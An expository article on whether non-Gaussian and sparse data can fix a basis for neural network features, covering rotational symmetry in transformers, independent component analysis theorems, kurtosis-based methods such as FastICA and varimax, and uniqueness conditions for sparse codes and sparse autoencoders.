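# Can non-Gaussian and sparse data fix a basis for neural network features?

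## Rotations, bases and what identifiability means

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, is that layer's *activation*. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Researchers who want to explain what a network computes usually look for meaningful directions in that space, such as one along which activations shift when a text is in French or when an image contains a curve. Writing a point as numbers requires a *basis*, a set of directions that defines the point's coordinates. The computer stores the coordinates in one such basis. Other bases describe the same points equally well, but an explanation of a network depends on which directions one takes to be the real ones.

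The problem already appears in two dimensions. Suppose the activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the next layer computes the weighted sum $2h_1 + h_2$, which is 10. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the second along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the same point has coordinates $(5, 0)$ and the weights $(2, 1)$ become $(2, -1)$. The sum is $2 \cdot 5 - 1 \cdot 0$, which is again 10. The first description has two active units and the second has one, but both give the same output, so we can't use the output to decide which is right.

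### Rotating a transformer

This freedom exists in full-sized language models, most of which are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that makes the freedom easy to see. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding (a vector the model looks up for that token). Every layer reads the stream through a matrix, does some computation, and adds the result back through another matrix. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

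Let $Q$ be a rotation, meaning a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$ (this lets in reflections as well, which changes nothing that matters here). To turn the stream from $h$ into $Qh$:

1. Replace the embedding matrix $E$ by $QE$, and every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $QW$. Every term in the sum then carries a factor $Q$, so the sum does too.
2. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $WQ^\top$. The reader now computes $WQ^\top Q h = Wh$, exactly what it computed before.

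Nothing inside any layer changes, and neither do the model's predictions. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods for large models, notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that if two neighbouring layers used different rotations, the model would need an extra matrix on the stream between them. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix.

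Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotations preserve length, unlike general linear maps, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix $M$ could replace $Q$, with $M^{-1}$ in the readers, but normalisation restricts the choice to rotations.

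Some normalisers also contain steps that act on each coordinate separately, and these can break the symmetry. RMSNorm often comes with a learned gain, a separate multiplier $\gamma_i$ for each coordinate. Scaling coordinates by different amounts and then rotating them generally gives a different result from rotating first. A gain just before a reading matrix does not break the symmetry, because one can multiply the gain into that matrix and rotate afterwards. Some models instead normalise a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that the gain then sits between the writing matrix and the stream, and the rotation no longer preserves the function. If the gains stay where they are, the symmetries that remain in general are *signed permutations*, which reorder the coordinates and may flip their signs, with the gains reordered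 to match. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works out the rules for that case. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gets round this by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm plus linear steps that neighbouring matrices can absorb, so the rewritten model has the full rotational symmetry.

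Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a 200-million-parameter transformer they had trained with an RMSNorm that had a single learned scale. They multiplied all the reading and writing matrices by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation and rose very slightly on average, by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random seeds.

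They ran the test because the coordinates of trained models do not look arbitrary. In a typical layer of their baseline model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates reached extreme values at some point in the test batch. If the model had picked its basis at random, a strong signal would spread over all the coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of its size in each. So the standard basis is a *privileged basis*, meaning that something about the system singles it out from its rotations. Swapping LayerNorm for RMSNorm did not remove the extremes. Next they trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extremes in the stream disappeared. That led them to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special, but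 they did not claim to have proved it. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories with plain stochastic gradient descent instead and found no privileged basis. This fits the suspicion well, but it is only one small model. I think the extremes result from how the model was trained, and they give little reason to think that each coordinate stands for something.

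### Where the architecture does choose

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers (MLPs). An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a larger hidden vector, applies a fixed function to each hidden number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The function might be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

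On the same two axes as before, ReLU turns the hidden vector $(3, -4)$ into $(3, 0)$. On the rotated axes the vector is $(-1.4, -4.8)$, so ReLU sets both numbers to zero, and rotating back gives $(0, 0)$. No change to the following weights can recover the 3. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. Permuting the coordinates before or after ReLU gives the same result, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact to disguise a model's feed-forward layers. *GaugeQuant* (2026) compares rotations in two parts of a transformer. One can rotate an attention head's value vectors and absorb the rotation into the weights on either side, but the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden layer.

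The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis by construction, and its coordinates are called *neurons*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as the minimal condition for asking whether a single neuron means anything, though having one does not guarantee that it does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is a large part of why people looked for other directions.

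### The same freedom in the data

Rotating a whole network is only a relabelling, because its activations and any meaningful directions in them all rotate together. The harder problem is to identify which directions generated a fixed set of activations.

The simplest model of how directions build data is linear:

$$x = As$$

Here $x$ is the observed vector, $s$ is a list of hidden variables, the *sources*, and each column of the *mixing matrix* $A$ is the direction along which one source pushes the data. An analyst sees many samples of $x$ and knows neither $A$ nor $s$. For any rotation $Q$,

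$$x = As = (AQ^\top)(Qs) = A's'.$$

The new directions $A'$ and sources $s'$ reproduce every data point exactly, so ruling them out takes a further condition. Requiring the sources to be uncorrelated with variance one is not enough. The covariance of $s$ is then the identity matrix $I$, and the covariance of $s' = Qs$ is $QIQ^\top = I$, so the rotated sources also meet the requirement.

The covariance of the data, $AA^\top$, is symmetric and so has only $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries, while the square matrix $A$ has $d^2$ unknowns. The difference, $d(d-1)/2$, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation, which is one in two dimensions and 818,560 in a stream with 1,280 coordinates. Any method that uses only variances and correlations, including principal component analysis, leaves all of these angles undetermined unless it adds a convention of its own.

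### What it means to identify something

Statisticians call a model's parameter *identifiable* if two different values of it never give the same distribution of data. Unlimited data would then determine its value. With Gaussian sources of equal variance, $A$ and $AQ^\top$ give identical distributions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. $A$ is therefore not identifiable, though $AA^\top$ is.

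Almost no interesting model fixes its unknowns completely, so a claim of identifiability needs to come with its *ambiguity class*, the set of changes that the data cannot rule out. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses a nested series of these classes: all invertible linear maps, then rotations with reflections and shifts, then signed permutations. The smallest class is about the best one can hope for, because the data don't determine the order or signs of the sources.

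The class of transformations allowed when matching representations matters a good deal in practice. One comparison took two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from independent training runs and measured the average mismatch between their representations relative to the size of the representation space. The error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid transformation (essentially a rotation), and 0.131 after the best linear map. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two runs was therefore a difference of axes.

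The same paper distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Here $f$ and $f'$ are what two independent training runs learn from the same data, and $u$ is the sources that generated it.

- *Statistical identifiability*: for some $g$ in the ambiguity class, $f$ and $g \circ f'$ agree to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. The runs agree with each other.
- *Structural identifiability*: for some $g$ in the class, $g \circ f$ and $u$ agree to within $\epsilon$. The runs agree with the truth.

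Structural identifiability is the stronger of the two, because runs that all land near the truth also land near one another. But runs can agree without being near the truth. For example, suppose the data follow a curve and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. Under the usual conditions there is exactly one best line, and with unlimited data every fit will give that line, even though the true relationship is a curve.

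Econometricians had the structural notion by 1950, when Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated an observed distribution. Later work on linear mixing models blurred the two notions, and Nelson and colleagues give a plausible reason. Nearly every theorem in that work assumes that the data really are a linear mixture of independent sources, and under that assumption a unique answer is also the right one. If the assumption is false, the data may have no independent decomposition, and then a theorem about its uniqueness doesn't apply. For neural networks, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) frames the concern as whether the model or the recovery procedure determines the recovered object.

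### More directions than dimensions

So far we have assumed as many sources as dimensions, but networks may represent more features than they have dimensions. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five input variables of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero on most inputs, the network stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because activating one direction looks like weakly activating its neighbours, but variables that are rarely active are rarely active together. Storing more features than dimensions along non-orthogonal directions is called *superposition*. The toy result makes it more plausible that large models do this too, but that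 is still a hypothesis. If they do, no rotation can align all the features with the axes, and we need to recover a list of more directions than dimensions, called an *overcomplete dictionary*.

The usual tool for learning such a list is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained on a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a *code* $z$, a long list of coefficients, typically as $z = \sigma(W(x - b))$. Here $\sigma$ enforces sparsity. A popular choice is TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = Dz + b'$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $b'$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each column of $D$, together with its coefficient on each input, is a *feature*. The set of positions where $z$ is non-zero is its *support*.

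A feature in this sense is something a method has learned, and a source is something that may have produced the data. Whether they coincide is a question of structural identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats this as impossible to check directly in a real model, since nobody has the true sources. It instead uses a definition that can be checked, under which SAEs are identifiable if two of them trained on the same activations give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation. Standard SAEs often fall short of this. Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the sources, but runs that disagree cannot all be close to the truth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists instability across random seeds among the failure modes of SAEs.

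The architecture cannot fix a basis for the residual stream, and correlations cannot fix one for the data, which leaves the shape of the data cloud. Suppose two sources are independent fair coins, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. Their joint values are the four corners of a square. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, its corners land on the axes, at $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated with variance one, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other must be zero. The shape therefore carries information about the axes in this example. A Gaussian cloud carries none because it looks the same from every angle, and so does a cloud spread evenly around a circle, which is not Gaussian. If the coordinates are independent, however, the Gaussian is the only rotation-invariant distribution. The remaining question is when,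 and under what assumptions, the distribution of the data can determine the axes that the architecture leaves open.

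## Why independent non-Gaussian sources fix the axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering hidden variables from mixtures of them. The standard example is a party where several people talk while several microphones record. Every microphone picks up every voice, each at its own loudness, and the task is to recover the separate voices without knowing where anyone stood. In the linear model $x = As$, $s$ contains the voices, called sources, $x$ contains the recordings, and the mixing matrix $A$ contains the loudnesses. Classical ICA assumes that the sources are independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others. It also assumes that there are as many recordings as sources, $A$ is invertible, and there is no noise. Economists apply the same method to shocks in an economy, and interpretability researchers have tried it on language models.

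### Whitening leaves only a rotation

The usual first step is to subtract the mean from the data and *whiten* them, which means transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $x$. If we choose the units of the sources so that each has variance one, then $\Sigma = AA^\top$. Whitening multiplies every data point by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so the whitened data obey the same model with mixing matrix $A' = \Sigma^{-1/2}A$. Because $A'A'^\top = I$, this matrix is a rotation (possibly with a reflection).

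For example, suppose that two sources push the data along the directions $(2, 2.2)$ and $(-1, 0.4)$. Both recordings then have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Two sources that push along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ give exactly the same variances and covariance. The whitening matrix for both cases is

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns the first pair of directions into $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the second pair into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each pair now consists of two perpendicular unit vectors, and a rotation of about 53 degrees takes one pair to the other. As before, covariances cannot determine this angle. Rohe and Zeng (2020) make the point about principal components in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Principal components scaled to variance one are whitened data, so they retain no information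 about the sources' averages and covariances. They do retain everything else about the sources' distribution, and any evidence about the angle has to come from those remaining properties.

### Maxwell's theorem and the circle

In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell published the result that if a random vector has independent coordinates and its distribution is the same after every rotation, then the vector is Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances.

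The reason is short if the vector has a continuous density. In two dimensions, rotation invariance means that the density depends only on the distance from the origin, so we can write it as $F(x^2 + y^2)$. Independence means that it is also a product $f(x)g(y)$. Setting $y = 0$ and then $x = 0$ expresses $f$ and $g$ through $F$, which gives

$$F(x^2)\,F(y^2) = F(0)\,F(x^2 + y^2).$$

Only exponentials turn sums into products in this way, so $F(r^2) = Ce^{-cr^2}$, which is the Gaussian density.

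Non-Gaussian data do not automatically have preferred axes, because the Gaussian is not the only rotation-invariant distribution, though people often say it is. One counterexample is the point $(\sqrt2\cos\theta, \sqrt2\sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ is uniformly random. Rotating the circle only shifts $\theta$, so the distribution stays the same. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, but neither is Gaussian, since neither can exceed $\sqrt2$. They are also strongly dependent, because the first coordinate determines the second up to its sign.

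A less obvious example has heavy tails and many zeros. We draw a standard Gaussian vector and toss a coin, then multiply the vector by $\sqrt2$ on heads or replace it with the zero vector on tails. Each coordinate is now zero half the time and occasionally large, so its histogram looks like that of a sparse source. But the distribution has no preferred axes, because the coin scales the whole vector and the Gaussian is rotationally symmetric. The histogram of a single coordinate therefore cannot establish that the coordinate is special, however non-Gaussian it is.

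### Comon's theorem

For independent non-Gaussian sources, Maxwell's theorem guarantees only that some rotation changes the distribution. To recover the sources, we also need to know that no rotation gives a second set of independent coordinates, even one with different distributions. Otherwise, two sets of independent sources could fit the same data, and an analyst would have no way to choose between them.

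Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich independently closed this gap in the early 1950s. They proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are independent of each other, then every $s_i$ with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. The sum and difference of any two independent non-Gaussian variables are therefore dependent. The two fair coins of the earlier square are an example, since their sum and difference are uncorrelated but dependent.

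We can prove the two-variable case for rotations in a few lines. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent with variance one, and rotate them by an angle $t$:

$$y_1 = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t, \qquad y_2 = -s_1\sin t + s_2\cos t.$$

The *characteristic function* of a variable $s$ is the average of $e^{ips}$ as a function of $p$, and it determines the distribution of $s$. Write $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Logarithms are useful here because they add up when variables are independent. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent too, then for small $p$ and $q$

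$$\psi_1(p\cos t - q\sin t) + \psi_2(p\sin t + q\cos t) = f(p) + g(q)$$

for some functions $f$ and $g$. Differentiating once in $p$ and once in $q$ removes the right-hand side and leaves

$$\sin t\cos t\,\big[\psi_2''(p\sin t + q\cos t) - \psi_1''(p\cos t - q\sin t)\big] = 0.$$

If $t$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the factor in front is zero, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. At any other angle, the bracket must be zero. Because the two arguments can vary independently, $\psi_1''$ and $\psi_2''$ must equal the same constant. Then $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are quadratic, and only Gaussian variables have a quadratic $\psi$.

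The general theorem takes its usual name from a 1994 paper by the signal processing researcher Pierre Comon. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof. Suppose $x = As$, where $A$ is invertible and the sources are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. If $x = A's'$ is another description with an invertible matrix and independent, non-constant sources, then $A'$ has the same columns as $A$ up to order and scale, and $s'$ has the same sources up to order, scale and a constant shift. If we also require the sources to have mean zero and variance one, the only freedom left is a signed permutation. The sources need not share a distribution or have finite variance, although whitening requires finite variance.

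Since both descriptions fit the data, $s' = Cs$ (up to a shift) for an invertible matrix $C$. If column $l$ of $C$ had two non-zero entries, two independent variables in $s'$ would both contain $s_l$, and $s_l$ would be Gaussian by the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. The column for each non-Gaussian source therefore has exactly one non-zero entry. If all the sources are non-Gaussian, this holds for every column, and because $C$ is invertible, every row also has exactly one non-zero entry. $C$ can then only reorder and rescale the sources.

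The axes are still fixed if one source is Gaussian. In whitened data the source directions are perpendicular, so once we know $d-1$ of them, the last must lie along the only line perpendicular to the rest. With two or more Gaussian sources, we can still recover the non-Gaussian directions, but we can recover the Gaussian sources only as a subspace, because the whitened data within it have the same distribution after any rotation. Suppose a 1,280-dimensional residual stream were a mixture of 1,000 non-Gaussian and 280 Gaussian sources. Independence would fix 1,000 directions and leave a 280-dimensional subspace free to rotate, which would reduce the number of free angles from 818,560 to 39,060.

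Forré also covers models with added Gaussian noise, and the argument for them works even with more sources than dimensions. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two have parallel directions, the distribution of the data determines every direction up to order and scale. The source values are harder to recover, because with more sources than dimensions $A$ has no inverse, and many combinations of source values produce the same data point.

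### Kurtosis at each angle

Comon's theorem guarantees that the right angle exists but gives no method for finding it. One method uses *excess kurtosis*, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one is $E[y^4] - 3$. The fourth power gives most of the weight to large values. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. It is $-1.2$ for a uniform distribution and $-2$ for a fair coin, the lowest possible value.

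Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent with excess kurtosis $k_1$ and $k_2$, and look at the data along a direction at angle $t$ from the first source axis. The coordinate there is $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$. When we expand $y^4$ and average, the terms with odd powers vanish because the sources have mean zero, and what remains is

$$E[y^4] = (3 + k_1)\cos^4 t + 6\cos^2 t\sin^2 t + (3 + k_2)\sin^4 t.$$

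The parts without $k_1$ or $k_2$ add up to $3(\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t)^2 = 3$. So the excess kurtosis at angle $t$ is

$$k_1\cos^4 t + k_2\sin^4 t.$$

For two Laplace sources this is 3 along either axis and falls to 1.5 halfway between them. For two Gaussians it is 0 at every angle. The last two rows of the table are the round clouds from the discussion of Maxwell's theorem. Their coordinates are dependent, so the formula does not apply, and their values come from a direct calculation instead.

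| Cloud | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Laplace sources | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two uniform sources | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| One Laplace, one Gaussian | 3 | 2.19 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two Gaussians | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points on a circle | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gaussian vector, kept or zeroed by a coin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The axes show up in how kurtosis varies with the angle. Its level at any one angle is a poor guide to them, since the circle has no axes but is further from Gaussian by this measure than the uniform sources.

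With $d$ independent sources, the excess kurtosis along a unit vector $w$ (written in source coordinates) is $\sum_j w_j^4 k_j$. Forré proves that its absolute value is largest on the axis of the source with the largest $|k_j|$. It shrinks quickly away from the axes. An equal mixture of $d$ Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of $3/d$, about 0.002 when $d$ is 1,280, because sums of many independent variables look nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

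Kurtosis can also miss sources that Comon's theorem covers. Consider a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. It is not Gaussian, since it takes only three values, but its excess kurtosis is exactly 0. Two independent copies form a nine-point grid with clear axes, but kurtosis can't identify those axes because the excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction. A method that uses another measure of non-Gaussianity can find them.

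### FastICA and how much data it needs

FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen developed in the 1990s, is among the most widely used ICA algorithms. The kurtosis version takes whitened data and a random unit vector $w$, and repeats one update:

$$w \leftarrow E\big[x\,(w^\top x)^3\big] - 3w, \qquad \text{then rescale } w \text{ to length one.}$$

The average is proportional to the gradient of the fourth moment, so it points towards directions with heavier tails. In source coordinates, the $j$-th entry of the average is $3w_j + k_j w_j^3$. Subtracting $3w$ removes the first term, so each step replaces $w_j$ by $k_j w_j^3$.

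Cubing the entries quickly makes the largest one dominate. With two Laplace sources and a start at $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, the ratio of the second entry to the first goes from 0.75 to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. In three steps the angle to the source axis falls from 37 degrees to about 0.02. If $k_j$ is negative, the vector flips sign at each step but settles on the same line. The user then finds further directions one at a time, keeping each perpendicular to those already found, or updates all of them together. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (Bing, He and colleagues, 2023) calls these the deflation and symmetric versions.

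With a finite sample, the averages are only approximate, so subtracting $3w$ leaves some error. The cubic term $k_j w_j^3$ is much larger than this error when the sources are strongly non-Gaussian. But if $k_j$ is close to zero, the error can be larger than the cubic term, which carries all the information about the axes, and the estimated axes then depend mostly on which sample was drawn.

The sample kurtosis of $n$ Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. For two sources that each have excess kurtosis $k$, the excess kurtosis of their projection drops by $k/2$ between an axis and the 45-degree line. It therefore takes roughly $96/k^2$ samples just to bring the noise down to the size of the drop. That is about 9,600 samples for $k = 0.1$ and 960,000 for $k = 0.01$.

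Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved a bound of this form for many sources at once. They studied varimax, an older procedure that picks the rotation with the largest total of fourth powers. Their sources all have the same positive excess kurtosis $k$, symmetric third moments (that is, zero), and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Varimax then finds the rotation reliably if $n$ exceeds a constant times the larger of

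$$\frac{d\log n}{k^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d^2\log^2 n}{k}.$$

They do not know whether this many samples are necessary when $k$ is close to zero. They showed that varimax fails when $n$ is below the order of $d^2$, even for sources whose kurtosis is well away from zero.

Varimax fails in that case because aiming axes at individual data points can score higher than finding the true axes. A typical data point in $d$ dimensions has length about $\sqrt d$. If an axis points almost straight at one data point, that point's coordinate on the axis is about $\sqrt d$, and its fourth power is about $d^2$. We can choose a rotation that does this for roughly $d/2$ points at once, which adds something of order $d^3$ to the total. The true axes gain only about $k\,d\,n$ over a random rotation, so they score lower when $n$ is well below $d^2$. For a 1,280-dimensional stream, $d^2$ is about 1.6 million.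 That many activations are easy to collect, since a language model produces one per token, but nearly Gaussian sources would require far more.

### Psychologists and their rotations

Psychologists faced the rotation problem long before ICA. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone was developing multiple factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. For example, two factors may reproduce most of the variation in students' answers to many exam questions. An analyst would like to call one factor linguistic and the other mathematical, but any rotation of the two factors reproduces the answers equally well.

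Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that makes the table of factor values as sparse as possible, which he called *simple structure*. His rules included that every row of the table should have at least one zero, and that for any two factors only a few rows should have non-zero values in both. If the rules hold, a scatter plot of two factors shows two lines of points running out from a cluster at the origin, which he called radial streaks. He worked by hand and judged the result by eye. As an example where this fails, he drew points spread evenly inside a circle and remarked that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

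He said the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956 Anderson and Rubin gave the standard form of the objection, which is that all rotations fit equally well under a model with Gaussian factors, so the chosen axes are not estimates of anything. Textbooks continued to repeat this result and to recommend rotation because it made the factors easier to interpret.

Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 replaced Thurstone's eye with a formula. For $n$ rows of whitened data and rotated values $y_{ij}$, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

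$$\sum_j\left[\frac1n\sum_i y_{ij}^4 - \Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

The bracket is the variance of the squared values in column $j$, which is large when a few values are big and the rest near zero. In whitened data the second term always equals one, so maximising the criterion is the same as maximising the total kurtosis. Bing and colleagues note that this is very close to what symmetric FastICA does with the kurtosis criterion.

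Rohe and Zeng used this connection to answer Anderson and Rubin. The objection holds for Gaussian factors, but by Maxwell's theorem independent factors of any other kind don't have full rotational freedom. Rohe and Zeng mainly assume that the factors are independent, with variance one and positive excess kurtosis. In the limit of unlimited data, the rotations that maximise varimax are then exactly the ones that recover the factors, up to sign and order. They also proved that a variable has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero more than 5/6 of the time, but not always, and its fourth moment is finite. Thurstone's inspection for zeros was therefore also a check of the kurtosis assumption. For a symmetric three-valued variable like the one above, being zero more than two-thirds of the time is enough.

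Their main illustration uses a table recording which of 102,660 words occur in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They computed 50 principal components, discarded twelve that a few outlying articles dominated, and kept the leading eight. Plots of these components show radial streaks at an angle to the axes, and after varimax the streaks lie along the axes. This is good evidence that the data are not rotation-invariant, but weaker evidence that the factors are independent, since nobody knows the true factors behind newspaper articles and the plots cannot show that the theorem's assumptions hold.

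The theorem is about the rotation with the highest varimax score, but an algorithm can stop at one of the score's many local peaks instead. According to Bing and colleagues, no algorithm then in use had been proven to find the right rotation. They proposed a variant that finds one direction at a time, and proved that it recovers a true direction if it starts close enough to one. They also gave two ways to choose the starting points. Their guarantee again requires independent factors with positive excess kurtosis.

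When sources have negative excess kurtosis, searching for sparse coordinates and searching for independent ones can give definite but different axes. The two fair coins are an example. Along the source axes, each coordinate is $\pm1$, with excess kurtosis $-2$. At 45 degrees, each coordinate is 0 half the time and otherwise $\pm\sqrt2$, with excess kurtosis $-1$. FastICA with the kurtosis criterion returns the source axes, where the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero. Varimax returns the 45-degree axes, where the kurtosis is highest and half the coordinates are zero. Comon's theorem supports FastICA's answer, because the coordinates are independent only along the source axes. Rohe and Zeng's theorem doesn't apply, since coins have negative excess kurtosis.

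## Why sparse codes can fix more directions than dimensions

The rotation methods of the previous section return at most as many directions as the data have dimensions, and those directions are perpendicular in whitened data. Under superposition, a layer with $d$ dimensions carries $m > d$ sources, so these methods cannot return a direction for every source, and the sources' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

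Three unit vectors in the plane give the smallest example. Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let three independent Laplace sources of variance one push the data along them. The covariance is 1.5 times the identity, so the data are already white apart from their scale. After rescaling to variance one, the excess kurtosis at angle $t$ is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\left[\cos^4 t + \cos^4(t - 60^\circ) + \cos^4(t - 120^\circ)\right].$$

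The bracket equals $9/8$ at every angle, so the excess kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction. Varimax and the kurtosis version of FastICA therefore cannot single out any direction, although the sources are as non-Gaussian as before.

The distribution still determines the three directions. The logarithm of its characteristic function is a sum of one-variable functions, $\psi_1(v_1\cdot p) + \psi_2(v_2\cdot p) + \psi_3(v_3\cdot p)$, and such a sum can have more terms than the data have dimensions. The proofs that Forré collects use the facts that one-variable functions along non-parallel directions can cancel in a sum only if they are polynomials, and that a variable whose log characteristic function is a polynomial must be Gaussian. This is why independence still fixes the directions in overcomplete ICA, where there are more sources than dimensions. In the example, the sixth cumulant, a higher-order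 relative of excess kurtosis, reveals the directions. It is about 9.2 along the three directions and 7.5 midway between them.

Knowing the dictionary is not enough to determine the source values from a data point. Because $v_2 = v_1 + v_3$, adding any number to the first and third sources and subtracting it from the second leaves the data point unchanged. When only the first source is on and equals 1, the best linear estimate of the sources is $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$. Overcomplete ICA therefore determines the dictionary, but no linear map recovers the code for each point. Sparsity can determine both the dictionary and the codes.

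### Recovering a code from a known dictionary

Sparse coding assumes that each data vector uses only a few directions from a long list. It writes $x = Dz$, where the dictionary $D$ has $m$ columns of length $d$ and the code $z$ is $k$-sparse, meaning it has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Since $m > d$, infinitely many codes rebuild any given $x$. If the dictionary is known, we can ask whether only one of these codes is $k$-sparse. Whether the data also determine the dictionary is a separate, harder question.

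Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, use the *spark* of $D$ to show when sparse codes are unique. The spark is the smallest number of columns of $D$ that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to the zero vector. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same point. Suppose $Dz = Dz'$ for two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Any $2k$ or fewer columns are linearly independent, so $z = z'$.

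The condition is also necessary for every $k$-sparse code to be unique. If some $2k$ or fewer columns are linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two $k$-sparse codes for the same point. The vectors in the plane have spark 3, so codes with one active direction are unique, but codes with two are not, since $v_1 + v_3 = v_2$.

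The spark can be at most $d + 1$, because any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability one, however many columns it has. In a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, codes with up to 640 active directions would then be unique. But the spark does not measure how close columns are to being dependent. If we moved $v_3$ to one degree from $v_1$, the spark would still be 3, yet a coefficient of 1 on either vector would give points only 0.017 apart, and a little noise would be enough to confuse them. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also intractable in general, since it requires a search through subsets of columns.

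*Mutual coherence* is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, written $\mu$. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so $k$-sparse codes are unique whenever

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

The three vectors have $\mu = 1/2$, which allows only $k = 1$. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, $\mu(k-1) < 1$, as enough for uniqueness. The three vectors satisfy it with $k = 2$, where uniqueness fails, so the stricter condition is the one to use.

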